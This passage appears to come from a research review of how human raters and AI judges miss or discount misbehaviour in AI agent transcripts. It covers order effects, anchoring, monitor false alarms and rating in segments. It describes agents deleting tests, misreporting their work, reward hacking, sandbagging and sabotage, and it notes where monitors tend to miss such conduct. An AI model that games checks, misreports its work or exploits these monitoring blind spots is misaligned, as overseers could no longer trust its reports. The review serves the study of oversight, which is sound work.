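Attention does not always get worse, however. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, and some said this made them more careful. Practice could also explain the improvement.

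Another reason to expect late misses is that people overlook rare targets. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%. Severe misbehaviour by agents can be nearly as rare, since Transluce found each of two kinds in about 2% of public coding sessions.

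The rarity of faults could create an order effect if readers learn what to expect as they go. At step 4 a reader knows little about how often the agent goes wrong, but after 35 clean steps they may have stopped expecting a fault. A long stretch of mediocre but harmless work could lower that expectation as much as impressive work could.

Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that even one success can make people check less carefully. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across all the sequences, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before a visible failure as after one.

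Faults were far more common in these experiments than in most reviewers' work. Half of the answers were wrong in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and two-thirds of the programs were defective in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If reviewers miss rare faults more often, as people do when searching for rare tools in cluttered pictures, they will miss a larger share in ordinary work than in these experiments, and a still larger share as agents improve.

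People can also stop looking for faults once they find one. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In 1990 Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays that already showed abnormalities, and radiologists became worse at detecting the original ones.

To see how this could affect a transcript, suppose it contains two equally visible faults. A reader notices a fault 80% of the time when they reach it, and after finding one they stop looking half the time. They will find the earlier fault in 80% of readings, but the later one in only

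0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48, or 48%

Here readers miss the late fault because something bad came before it, so a good opening would help them find it. In the running example, someone who finds the deletion at step 36 might not go on to compare it with the misleading report at step 40. How much this affects the rating depends on the scoring rule. If raters score a run by its worst moment, missing a milder second fault does not change the rating.

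Some studies cannot show how often people miss a second fault, because their instructions make readers stop at the first. In *StepShield*, engineers flagged only the first suspicious step, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' study looked for the first wrong one.

### Separating tiredness from trust

If readers flag fewer late faults, they may have become worse at recognising them, or they may need stronger evidence before they call something a fault. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting what readers do when nothing is wrong. A hit is a faulty segment that the reader flags, and a false alarm is a clean segment that they flag. The two measures are

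d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the reader's ability to tell faulty segments from clean ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reader requires before flagging a segment. It is 0 for a reader with no bias for or against flagging and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

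The table gives invented results for four readers of late segments.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and neutral | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Tired | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Trusting | 69% | 7% | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Fresh, but skips half the segments | 42% | 8% | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The tired and trusting readers catch the same share of faults. The tired reader is worse than the fresh reader at telling faulty segments from clean ones, so they miss more faults and raise more false alarms. The trusting reader can tell the segments apart almost as well as the fresh reader but is less willing to flag a doubtful one, so they also miss more faults but raise fewer false alarms.

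Real results may be harder to interpret if people skip segments. They never flag what they have not read, which lowers d′ but also makes them look very trusting. Researchers would need some record of what people read, or a question about each segment, to avoid mistaking skimming for trust.

The formulas give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.6 for the ordinary display in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The positive c means that participants leaned towards accepting the agent's answers, even though half were wrong. A neutral reader with the same sensitivity would have caught about 77% of the wrong answers instead of 54%, but would also have rejected about 23% of the right ones instead of 8%. These figures come from only 48 judgments, so they are very rough.

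Even a reliable increase in c (a stricter criterion for reporting misbehaviour) late in a transcript could have causes other than a good opening. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people also became more cautious about reporting signals during a long watch. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to compare good openings with equally long openings that are free of faults but unimpressive.

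### The agent's closing report

A transcript ends with the agent's own report of its work, which may be freshest in a reader's mind when they choose a score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the recorded tool calls in the SWE-chat collection. Sessions had a median of 59 actions, and reports had a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions.

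A summary has to leave most things out, but a short one is only a weak sign of trouble. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed its code than in other sessions. Readers cannot assume that the agent did nothing important at a step because the summary omits it.

Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One stated that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They had selected the claims to cover different verdicts by a model judge, so this is not an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

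When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done (rank correlation of 0.55 between the size of the departure and this tendency). In the running example, the closing report likewise describes the planned conversion and leaves out the deletion. The measure compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it does not show that the reports were false.

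Many people read the agent's conclusion before its steps, or instead of them. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants focused on the final result, and others looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that the 17 developers interviewed also relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full review. Twelve of those developers worked at the same company, and most had given their agents fairly small tasks.

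Someone who starts with the closing report forms their first impression from the end of the transcript. After reading that the tests are converted, they may see the deleted test as a minor detail or never look for it. But a sceptical reader could use the report as a list of claims to check. If the agent says it converted nine files, they can open all nine, which makes the missing test easier to find.

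This works only if the reader checks the claims against something other than the agent's account. In the display with the linked checklist, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked requirements as complete based on the agent's record, so a false statement in the record could lead to a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may be part of why people were more confident in wrong answers.

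## Does the transcript rated before change the rating of the next one?

People usually rate transcripts in a queue, so their ratings can depend on the order of the transcripts as well as the order of events within each one. Suppose a rater finishes the run with the deleted test and then opens a clean run by another agent. If the first run changes the score the rater gives the second, that is a carry-over effect. Researchers have found such effects among judges, loan officers, sports officials and data annotators. Most are small, and they don't all go in the same direction.

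### Contrast, assimilation, streak avoidance and drift

To measure carry-over, researchers could give the same clean transcript to two comparable groups, one of which has just rated a bad transcript and the other a good one. The effect is the difference between their mean ratings of the clean transcript:

C = R(after bad) − R(after good)

The table shows four ways in which a queue might affect ratings.

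| Effect | What the rater does | Clean transcript after a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Exaggerates the difference from the last transcript | Rated too high |
| Assimilation | Pulls the new rating towards the last one | Rated too low |
| Streak avoidance | Expects good and bad transcripts to alternate | Passes too easily |
| Drifting standards | Becomes stricter or more lenient over the queue | Depends on its place in the queue |

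Contrast and streak avoidance both make C positive, but streak avoidance starts before the rater reads any of the next transcript, while contrast requires having seen both. Streak avoidance comes from the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that tails is "due" after several heads. A rater who has just given one transcript a failing grade expects the next to be better. Drift alone leaves C at zero if the clean transcript is in the same position in both queues.

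Whether contrast or assimilation occurs may depend on what people look for. According to *Everything is relative*, a 2002 lecture on social judgment, people judge something as closer to a standard when they look for similarities (assimilation) and further from it when they look for differences (contrast). Raters might therefore give two runs of the same task more similar ratings than they otherwise would, while a clean run might look especially good after a shocking one.

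Raters can sometimes notice that earlier items are affecting their ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

In studies of real decisions, cases may not arrive in random order, so accurate decisions can look as if the previous case influenced them. Accurate decisions would alternate if good and bad cases happened to alternate, and they would look like assimilation if similar cases came together.

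Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, dealt with this problem differently in three settings. In each, they estimated

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls

where Yₜ is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if it is not. A negative β₁ means that people are less likely to decide favourably straight after a favourable decision.

The highest-stakes setting was American asylum courts, where the researchers analysed 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and judges took them in order of arrival. A surge of refugees from one conflict would make consecutive cases more alike, which would hide streak avoidance rather than create it. The researchers also controlled for recent decisions by other judges in the same court.

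Overall, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case than after denying it. The gap was 3.3 points in a narrower sample, where both cases came on the same day and had started in the same way (by the applicant's choice or after an arrest). This sample also left out judges who granted or denied nearly every case that started that way. Judges in it were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. The data could not show which individual decisions were wrong.

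In the second setting, an experiment in India, experienced loan officers judged real applications that had already been processed. Each session presented six applications in random order, and the researchers knew which loans were sound. When officers earned money for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. Among those with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 percentage points, enough to reverse about 9% of their decisions. With stronger rewards for accuracy, the overall effect was no longer significant.

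This experiment had a flaw, because most sessions contained exactly four sound loans and two unsound ones. In those sessions, a loan was 60% likely to be sound if the previous one was sound, and 80% likely if the previous one was unsound. But the officers were poor at telling them apart, approving 78% of sound loans and 62% of unsound ones, so this imbalance would account for less than one of the 8 points. The result also changed little when Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of the current loan.

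The third setting was baseball, where pitches do not come in random order because pitchers adapt to the game. The researchers used tracking data that recorded where about 1.5 million pitches crossed the plate. If the batter does not swing, the umpire should call a strike when the pitch passes through a defined zone and a ball when it does not. For pitches in the same location, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

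Transcript raters also face many borderline cases, and contractors paid a flat rate have little financial reason to be accurate. But asylum judges who nearly always gave the same answer showed almost no streak avoidance. If severe misbehaviour is as rare as Transluce found, a rater looking for it would likewise pass nearly every run. Streak avoidance seems a greater risk in a collection like OSReward, where more than half of the runs failed.

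These results might instead reflect contrast. To test this, the researchers compared cases that followed the same decision and checked whether the quality of the previous case still affected the next decision. It had no reliable effect among asylum judges or loan officers. This favours streak avoidance, but the researchers could not rule out contrast because their measures of quality were imperfect.

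The asylum results also complicate the idea that similarity leads to assimilation. Judges' tendency to rule the opposite way from their previous case was three times as strong when consecutive applicants had the same nationality. Rating two runs by the same agent in a row might therefore make their verdicts differ more, the opposite of what the lecture's account suggests.

### Gymnasts and divers

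In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006), gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had scored highly. This looks like assimilation, but the gymnasts did not compete in random order. If coaches or organisers place gymnasts of similar ability next to each other, their scores will be similar even if the judges are unbiased.

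*Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) avoided this problem by studying finals in which the order was drawn by lot. It confirmed that the order was unrelated, on average, to gymnasts' ranking in the qualifying round. Across 862 men's and 572 women's routines from 18 major tournaments, it found no relationship between a gymnast's execution score and the score of the gymnast before.

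Female gymnasts who performed later did get higher execution scores, by 0.01 to 0.03 points (out of 10) for each place in the order, which would give the last of eight finalists 0.07 to 0.21 points more than the first. Men's scores showed no such increase. The judges may have become more generous, but later gymnasts may also have performed better because they knew what score they had to beat. An agent can't benefit in this way from having its transcript rated late, so transcript ratings could test more cleanly whether raters' standards drift.

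*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports that judges in 2012 and 2016 showed contrast, giving higher scores after a poor dive and lower scores after a good one. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* describes most of these effects as medium-sized. Grouping similar divers together would make neighbouring scores more alike, so it can't easily explain the contrast.

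Judges may also avoid extreme scores at the start of a competition, while they work out how to use the scale. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes this pattern and how gymnastics coaches exploit it by putting their best performer last. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged the same gymnastics performance. The 21 who expected to judge only one performance used extreme categories more often than the 20 who expected a series.

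If transcript raters do the same, they might give the running example 40 out of 100 when it comes first in the queue and 20 when it comes thirtieth. Rating a few practice transcripts first, with scores that don't count, might let them settle on a standard.

### Carry-over in annotation work

Annotating text is closer to rating transcripts than judging sport is. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language, in batches of 50. They estimated that annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. The researchers suggest that tiredness or boredom might be the cause, but they could not test this.

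The evidence for this drift is weaker than the reported p values suggest. Fifteen people labelled each batch, all in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. If the more offensive tweets happened to come early, that would affect all 15 people's labels. The published standard errors match those from treating all 44,550 labels as independent, which makes the estimated effect of position look more precise than it is.

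*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined how the previous item affects the next rating. In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next more than they should have. When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, their scores instead shifted toward the quality of the previous item, an effect called assimilation. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one.

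Raters might therefore tend to alternate when they give pass-fail verdicts and to stay close to their previous score when they give numbers, but the diving results don't fit this pattern. Nobody can yet predict with confidence whether a transcript's rating would move toward the previous one or away from it.

### When agreement is misleading

Mathur and colleagues also tested whether averaging more workers' scores would remove the bias. With 15 workers per translation, the gap fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, because everyone had seen the translations in the same order. A simple way to write a rating is

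rating = true quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging ratings reduces individual error because one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate. It doesn't reduce a bias that the annotators share. Annotators can also agree closely while sharing a bias, for example when they all forgive faults late in a transcript.

For example, suppose ten raters all read the clean transcript straight after the one with the deleted test, and each rates it 8 points too high. Their average is then also 8 points too high. If each rater has a different queue instead, only some will read the two transcripts in that order. The ten ratings will agree less, but their average will probably be more accurate.

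Numerical anchoring can also create agreement among raters. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate 50 sets of chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Of these workers, 41 also saw a standard reply with a score of 100, and their average ratings were closer to 100 than the other workers' ratings. The averages were 72.9 with the standard reply and 58.9 without it when both questions were on one screen, and 69.0 and 61.3 when the questions were on separate screens.

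The table shows how consistent the workers were with each other, using a measure on which 1 means perfect consistency.

| Question and layout | No standard reply | Standard reply scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, same screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Coherence, same screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain why consistency rose in three of the four comparisons. But the standard reply may also have shown people what a high score meant, which would be a real improvement. The study had no independently correct scores, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

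Guidance that increases agreement does not always make people uncritical. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators with good computer-suggested labels became more consistent, but the share of suggestions they accepted barely changed between the first and second rounds, going from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. If they had increasingly trusted the suggestions without checking, these rates should have risen. High agreement is therefore a reason to check ratings against a known answer, but it is not in itself evidence of bias.

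### Shuffled queues, reference transcripts and breaks

Workers can rate separate transcripts in any order, unlike the steps of a run. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order. The effect of the previous transcript then varies between workers instead of biasing all their ratings in the same way, so averaging can reduce it.

Shuffling also prevents drift from looking like a difference between agents. Suppose raters read 25 runs by agent A and then 25 by agent B, and their standards drift as fast as Beck and colleagues estimated for offensive language. They would flag B's runs about 2 percentage points less often than A's, even if the two agents behaved equally well.

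But shuffling the transcripts does not correct any single rating. If only one person reads a run and decides whether it was a serious incident, their verdict may still depend on what they read before. To offset this, several people would have to rate the run, each after reading different transcripts.

A team can detect drift by inserting reference transcripts, whose scores are known or previously agreed, at intervals in the queue. Raters should not know which transcripts these are or what scores they have, or the references could become anchors. If everyone's scores for them rise over the day, the team can detect a shared change that agreement statistics would miss.

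One reference transcript is not enough to show that a rater's standards have shifted, because people are inconsistent even when their standards stay the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 items and the other for 67, and their changes showed no significant tendency in one direction.

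Showing raters the same long transcript twice creates a problem that repeating a short text may not, because a rater who remembers a detail such as a deleted test will recognise the run and may repeat their earlier score. A team could instead use several transcripts that a careful panel has given the same score. It should also vary what comes before them, because if they always follow a clean run, the team cannot tell whether contrast with the previous transcript affects the ratings.

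Breaks may weaken the influence of the last transcript. In the asylum courts, judges' tendency to decide the opposite way from their previous case was about twice as strong within a day as from one day to the next, although this difference was not significant. Umpires showed a significantly stronger effect when the two calls were on consecutive pitches.

But standards can also shift over a break. In the study of writing style, one annotator labelled 5.6% of a group of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There was no clear trend within either batch. A team that schedules breaks should therefore include reference transcripts soon after each one.

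## Do model judges show order effects, and do they sway the human reader?

When there are many transcripts, a model often reads them all first, and people see only its flags, scores or summaries. When METR (2026) investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine. Its staff had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". If a model gives too much weight to one part of a transcript, the people who rely on it can end up with the same bias, even if they would have weighed the parts evenly themselves.

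### Order within one transcript

People's order effects depend partly on whether they update their opinion as they read or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the timing of the question does not affect language models in the same way. This difference appeared across many models, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors. A person and a model judge could therefore follow the same procedure, such as scoring the running example after each of its nine files, and err in opposite directions. Switching to a newer judge might make this worse.

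Other experiments offer no simple rule for predicting a model's bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 consistently favoured early material, but the effect was five times as large in one test condition as in another. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), models comparing several options favoured the first or a later one depending on how good the options were. The researchers had not seen this pattern reported in people.

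Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that the advantages of early and late positions change as the input approaches the model's maximum length. A judge that does well on 40-step runs might therefore behave differently on a run with 554 tool calls.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and kept the other nine the same. A team could test its own judge in the same way by moving the deletion in the running example from file to file. If each version is given to the judge in a new conversation, the earlier versions can't affect its rating, whereas a person who read them all would remember the earlier ones.

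*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) offers a little direct evidence from agent transcripts. The team had a model judge and human reviewers look for hallucinations in 225 runs by agents doing simulated industrial maintenance. A hallucination was any reasoning, action or claim that the evidence did not support or that broke the task's rules. The judge seemed better at finding hallucinations in later steps, perhaps because it had more context by then. But the team gives no figures for this, and the later hallucinations may have been more obvious.

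If the model writes a summary instead of a verdict, order can affect what the reader learns about the run. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that models' summaries of several news articles stayed closest to the article the model read first. This may not apply to a transcript, which is a single connected record. If it does, a summary of the running example could describe the careful early work in detail and leave out the deletion.

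### Carry-over between items

Earlier items can also influence how model judges rate later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

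The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons overall and in 29.3% of those about code. The effect was about twice as large for items the model was already very uncertain about. It was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano, but both are now old models.

Temkit describes an average shift of about five percentage points towards the earlier verdicts. The direction is doubtful, though, because the paper defines its measure as

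bias score = P(main earlier verdict, with history) − P(same verdict, without history)

A positive score therefore means that the model moved towards the earlier verdicts. The formula uses "no" for evenly split histories. The table shows the average scores and what they imply if the formula is right.

| Earlier verdicts | Bias score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points |
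| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10 points |

On this reading, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and harsh histories did so by about 6 points more than favourable ones. That difference would be a contrast effect, in which judgements move away from the earlier verdicts. In a separate measurement, two small models became more likely to begin their answer with "yes" after either kind of one-sided history, which supports this reading. But Temkit's text describes the negative scores as a shift towards "no". The five-point figure is the average of the table's three scores, which measure movement towards different answers, so it isn't the size of any one shift.

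Across the 12 models, 5 earlier turns had about the same effect as 50. Temkit also had two small models judge code after a 50-turn conversation with five turns biased towards "no", placed at the start, at the end or throughout. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, so the position of the biased turns appeared to make no difference.

However, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 after 50 evenly split turns, an average of about −0.38. The five biased turns seem to have added almost nothing to the effect of the other 45, in which case their position could hardly have mattered.

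These results concern carry-over, not primacy within a transcript. Temkit kept the item being judged the same and varied the verdicts on other items, which is like changing the runs that come before the running example in a queue.

A team can prevent carry-over between transcripts by having the model judge each one in a new conversation, an option that human raters don't have, but this doesn't prevent order effects within a transcript. Carry-over can also occur within a single transcript if the judge scores it in segments in the same conversation. For example, if the judge has scored the first eight files favourably, those verdicts are still in its context when it scores the ninth.

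### What a model's verdict does to the reader

METR warned that its investigators' impressions of the Hugging Face attack were "likely colored by analysis agents' biases". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) says METR also found that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Semafor describes a case where an analysis agent failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

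A judge like this might accept the agent's reasoning at step 36 of the running example and tell the reader that the agent removed one unimportant test. The reader would then see an excuse for the deletion before opening the transcript, and might discount the deletion regardless of how good the first 35 steps were.

Badave and colleagues had people review transcripts "blind" to the judge's verdicts to prevent anchoring. But according to their detailed protocol, the reviewers' files included the verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first, which is a much weaker safeguard than leaving it out. The study had no group assigned to read the verdict first, so it cannot show how much difference blinding made. In 48 of 224 runs, reviewers disagreed with the judge about whether there was a hallucination, so they did not simply copy its verdicts.

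In the anchoring experiment by Wu and colleagues, a number that came late influenced estimates less than an early one, but it still shifted them about a third of the way from the true value towards that number. Showing the model's score only after someone has read the transcript may therefore weaken the score's influence without removing it.

Those participants had not stated an estimate before they saw the number, but stating one first may not be enough to keep people from being swayed. In a study by Jones and colleagues, many students gave up a confident, correct answer when a chatbot argued against it.

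Reviewers are sometimes right to change their minds after seeing a judge's verdict, because a good judge's verdict is evidence, unlike the numbers in the anchoring experiment. A reviewer who missed the deletion should lower their score after learning of it from the verdict.

### The cost of false alarms

How much to trust a flag depends partly on how often the model flags clean runs. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests of automatic monitors with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a setting that flagged 5% of clean runs, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). METR had found catch rates of 80–90% at the same setting in 2025. METR also cautioned that the sandbagging runs were often obvious because researchers had told the agents to misbehave. Subtler cases could be harder to catch.

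Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the misbehaviour also produced more false alarms. They think the models are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when catching nearly every case is very important. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

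That ratio depends heavily on how rare misbehaviour is. The next table assumes 10,000 runs and a judge that flags 90% of faulty runs and 5% of clean ones.

| Share of runs with a fault | Faulty runs caught | Faulty runs missed | False alarms | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 5% |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 73% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 499 | 97% |

The middle row is close to the rate at which Zhang found each kind of severe misbehaviour in public coding sessions. If a person spends 14 minutes on each flagged run, roughly the pace of the OSReward annotators, reviewing all 670 takes about 156 hours, including 114 on false alarms. Reading all 10,000 runs would take more than 2,300 hours.

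Flags also change how often the reader expects to find a fault. In the middle row, 27% of flagged runs contain a fault, compared with 2% of all runs, so the reader is no longer looking for something very rare. But a reader who finds that about three out of four flags are wrong may start dismissing them too quickly. Among the runs that the model passed, faults are even rarer than among all runs (about one in 470), so they are probably even easier to miss.

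When most runs in a collection contain faults, a judge's flags can look reliable even if it often flags clean runs. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 80% of the runs flagged by the judge that Badave and colleagues used. But they also found hallucinations in 68% of all the runs, and the judge flagged 36 of the 71 runs they considered clean. At that rate, it would overwhelm reviewers of ordinary coding sessions with false alarms.

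The rule for turning suspicions into a flag also matters, and a rule that works well on one set of runs may not work well on another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flags a run if the judge calls one action malicious or three actions suspicious. The rule about three suspicious actions added eight correct detections and one false alarm in one set of runs, but two correct detections and five false alarms in another.

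### Model first, human first or separate readings

When a reader sees the model's findings first, they can inherit its order effect. Suppose that readers notice the deletion 95% of the time if the model has flagged it, but only 25% of the time if the model has passed the run. Suppose also that the model catches 90% of early deletions and 60% of late ones. The readers' detection rates are then

early deletion: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88

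late deletion: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67

The readers now miss more late deletions than early ones, although position has no direct effect on the readers themselves. The model may still be worth using. If these readers would notice only half of the deletions without its help, the model improves their detection of both early and late deletions, but it creates a 21-point gap between the two detection rates.

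If the human goes first, they record a score and list faults before seeing the model's findings. They can then reopen the transcript at any step they missed and revise the score. Keeping both scores lets the team see how much the model's verdict changed each reader's score, and in which cases. But a person has to read every run in full, and may read less carefully if they know a model will check their work.

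With separate readings, neither the person nor the model sees the other's verdict, and someone else settles disagreements. This protects the human score best. In Badave and colleagues' collection, settling the 48 disagreements would take about eight hours of extra reading at the reviewers' usual 8 to 12 minutes per run. Runs on which both agree would get no further check, so a late fault that both missed would go undetected.

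The second reading adds more if people and models miss different faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two audits by one AI model found 17 of 33 acts of sabotage at least in part, as many as all the human audits combined. Together, the human and model audits would find about three-quarters of the sabotage if their misses were unrelated, but only the same 17 acts if they missed the same cases.

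For a single run that might be a serious incident, separate readings seem worth the extra time. With thousands of runs, the model usually has to judge them first. People can still read a random sample, including some runs the model passed, without seeing its verdicts. If severe faults are as rare as in the middle row of the table, a sample of 500 passed runs would contain only about one, so such a sample is much better for checking how often the model misses common, milder faults.

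## Does rating a transcript in segments help?

In segment-level rating, readers give each part of a transcript its own score or verdict, and a rule chosen in advance combines them. This could reduce how often readers miss or discount misbehaviour. In the running example, readers would have to answer a question about the ninth test file, so they would be less likely to scroll past the deletion. The rule would determine how much the deletion counts. But researchers don't seem to have tested whether segment ratings reduce order effects, and the method also creates problems, including more false alarms.

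### Where to cut

The simplest approach is to cut a transcript into equal lengths, but this can separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which uses a model to assess long runs, warns that such cuts can lead the model to report faults that aren't there or mark down sound work. Its method looks for safe places to cut and carries a memory of earlier parts forward.

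In the running example, cutting after every five steps would separate the deletion at step 36 from the agent's earlier work on the same file. Cutting after each file gives nine segments of four steps, plus a tenth for the final tests and the report.

A single fault can still span more than one segment. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore merges people's labels into "failure groups" when one failure covers several neighbouring steps. Otherwise, a fault that spans three segments would lower the average three times.

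Runs with sub-agents are harder to divide, because one step of the main agent can contain many smaller ones. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool that displays the steps as a nested list. If a step contains smaller steps, the tool selects only the smaller ones, so that nobody labels the same work twice.

A verdict on a whole transcript can miss problems within the run. In one of their examples, the agents answered a trivia question correctly, so the run counted as a success. But they had wasted eight search cycles, and a sub-agent checking whether a man was an actor reasoned that he was a software engineer and then answered "yes".

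### What people rate in current datasets

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 305 runs by agents that operate computers. They divided each task into an average of about nine subgoals, which the agent had to complete in order. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

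A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's labels. The two agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the choice of subgoal. The annotation rules probably helped raise the subgoal figure, because people could only keep the previous step's subgoal or move to the next subgoal.

Under this scheme, the deletion at step 36 would be harder to overlook because it would leave the ninth subgoal incomplete. But an agent that failed to convert the file and honestly said so would get the same labels. A safety rating needs a separate question for each segment, such as whether the agent weakened a check or misreported its work.

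*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) comes closer to this. Three annotators labelled each of 2,264 actions as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned, with a kappa of 0.84. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled the quality of every step and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). People can therefore judge single steps fairly consistently, at least when the categories are clear.

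In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had four people grade 128 runs by an agent using a simulated iPhone. The graders decided whether each run succeeded overall and whether it met each of the task's roughly eight criteria. Agreement between each person and a model judge, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 0.72 for the criteria and from 0.64 to 0.92 for overall success.

Jang and colleagues interpret the narrower range as a sign that people judge criteria more consistently than whole tasks. This evidence is weak because each person graded more than 200 criteria but only 26 to 47 tasks, and kappa varies more by chance in small samples. When the researchers pooled all four people's answers, agreement was higher for whole tasks (0.77) than for criteria (0.69). No two people graded the same run, so none of these figures measures agreement between people.

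The iOSWorld results are more useful for deciding what to ask raters. The model judge's ratings matched people's on all 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but differed on 15% of those about what the agent reported or answered. Raters will probably answer "Did the agent delete a test?" more consistently than "Was the agent's report fair?", although a safety review needs both questions.

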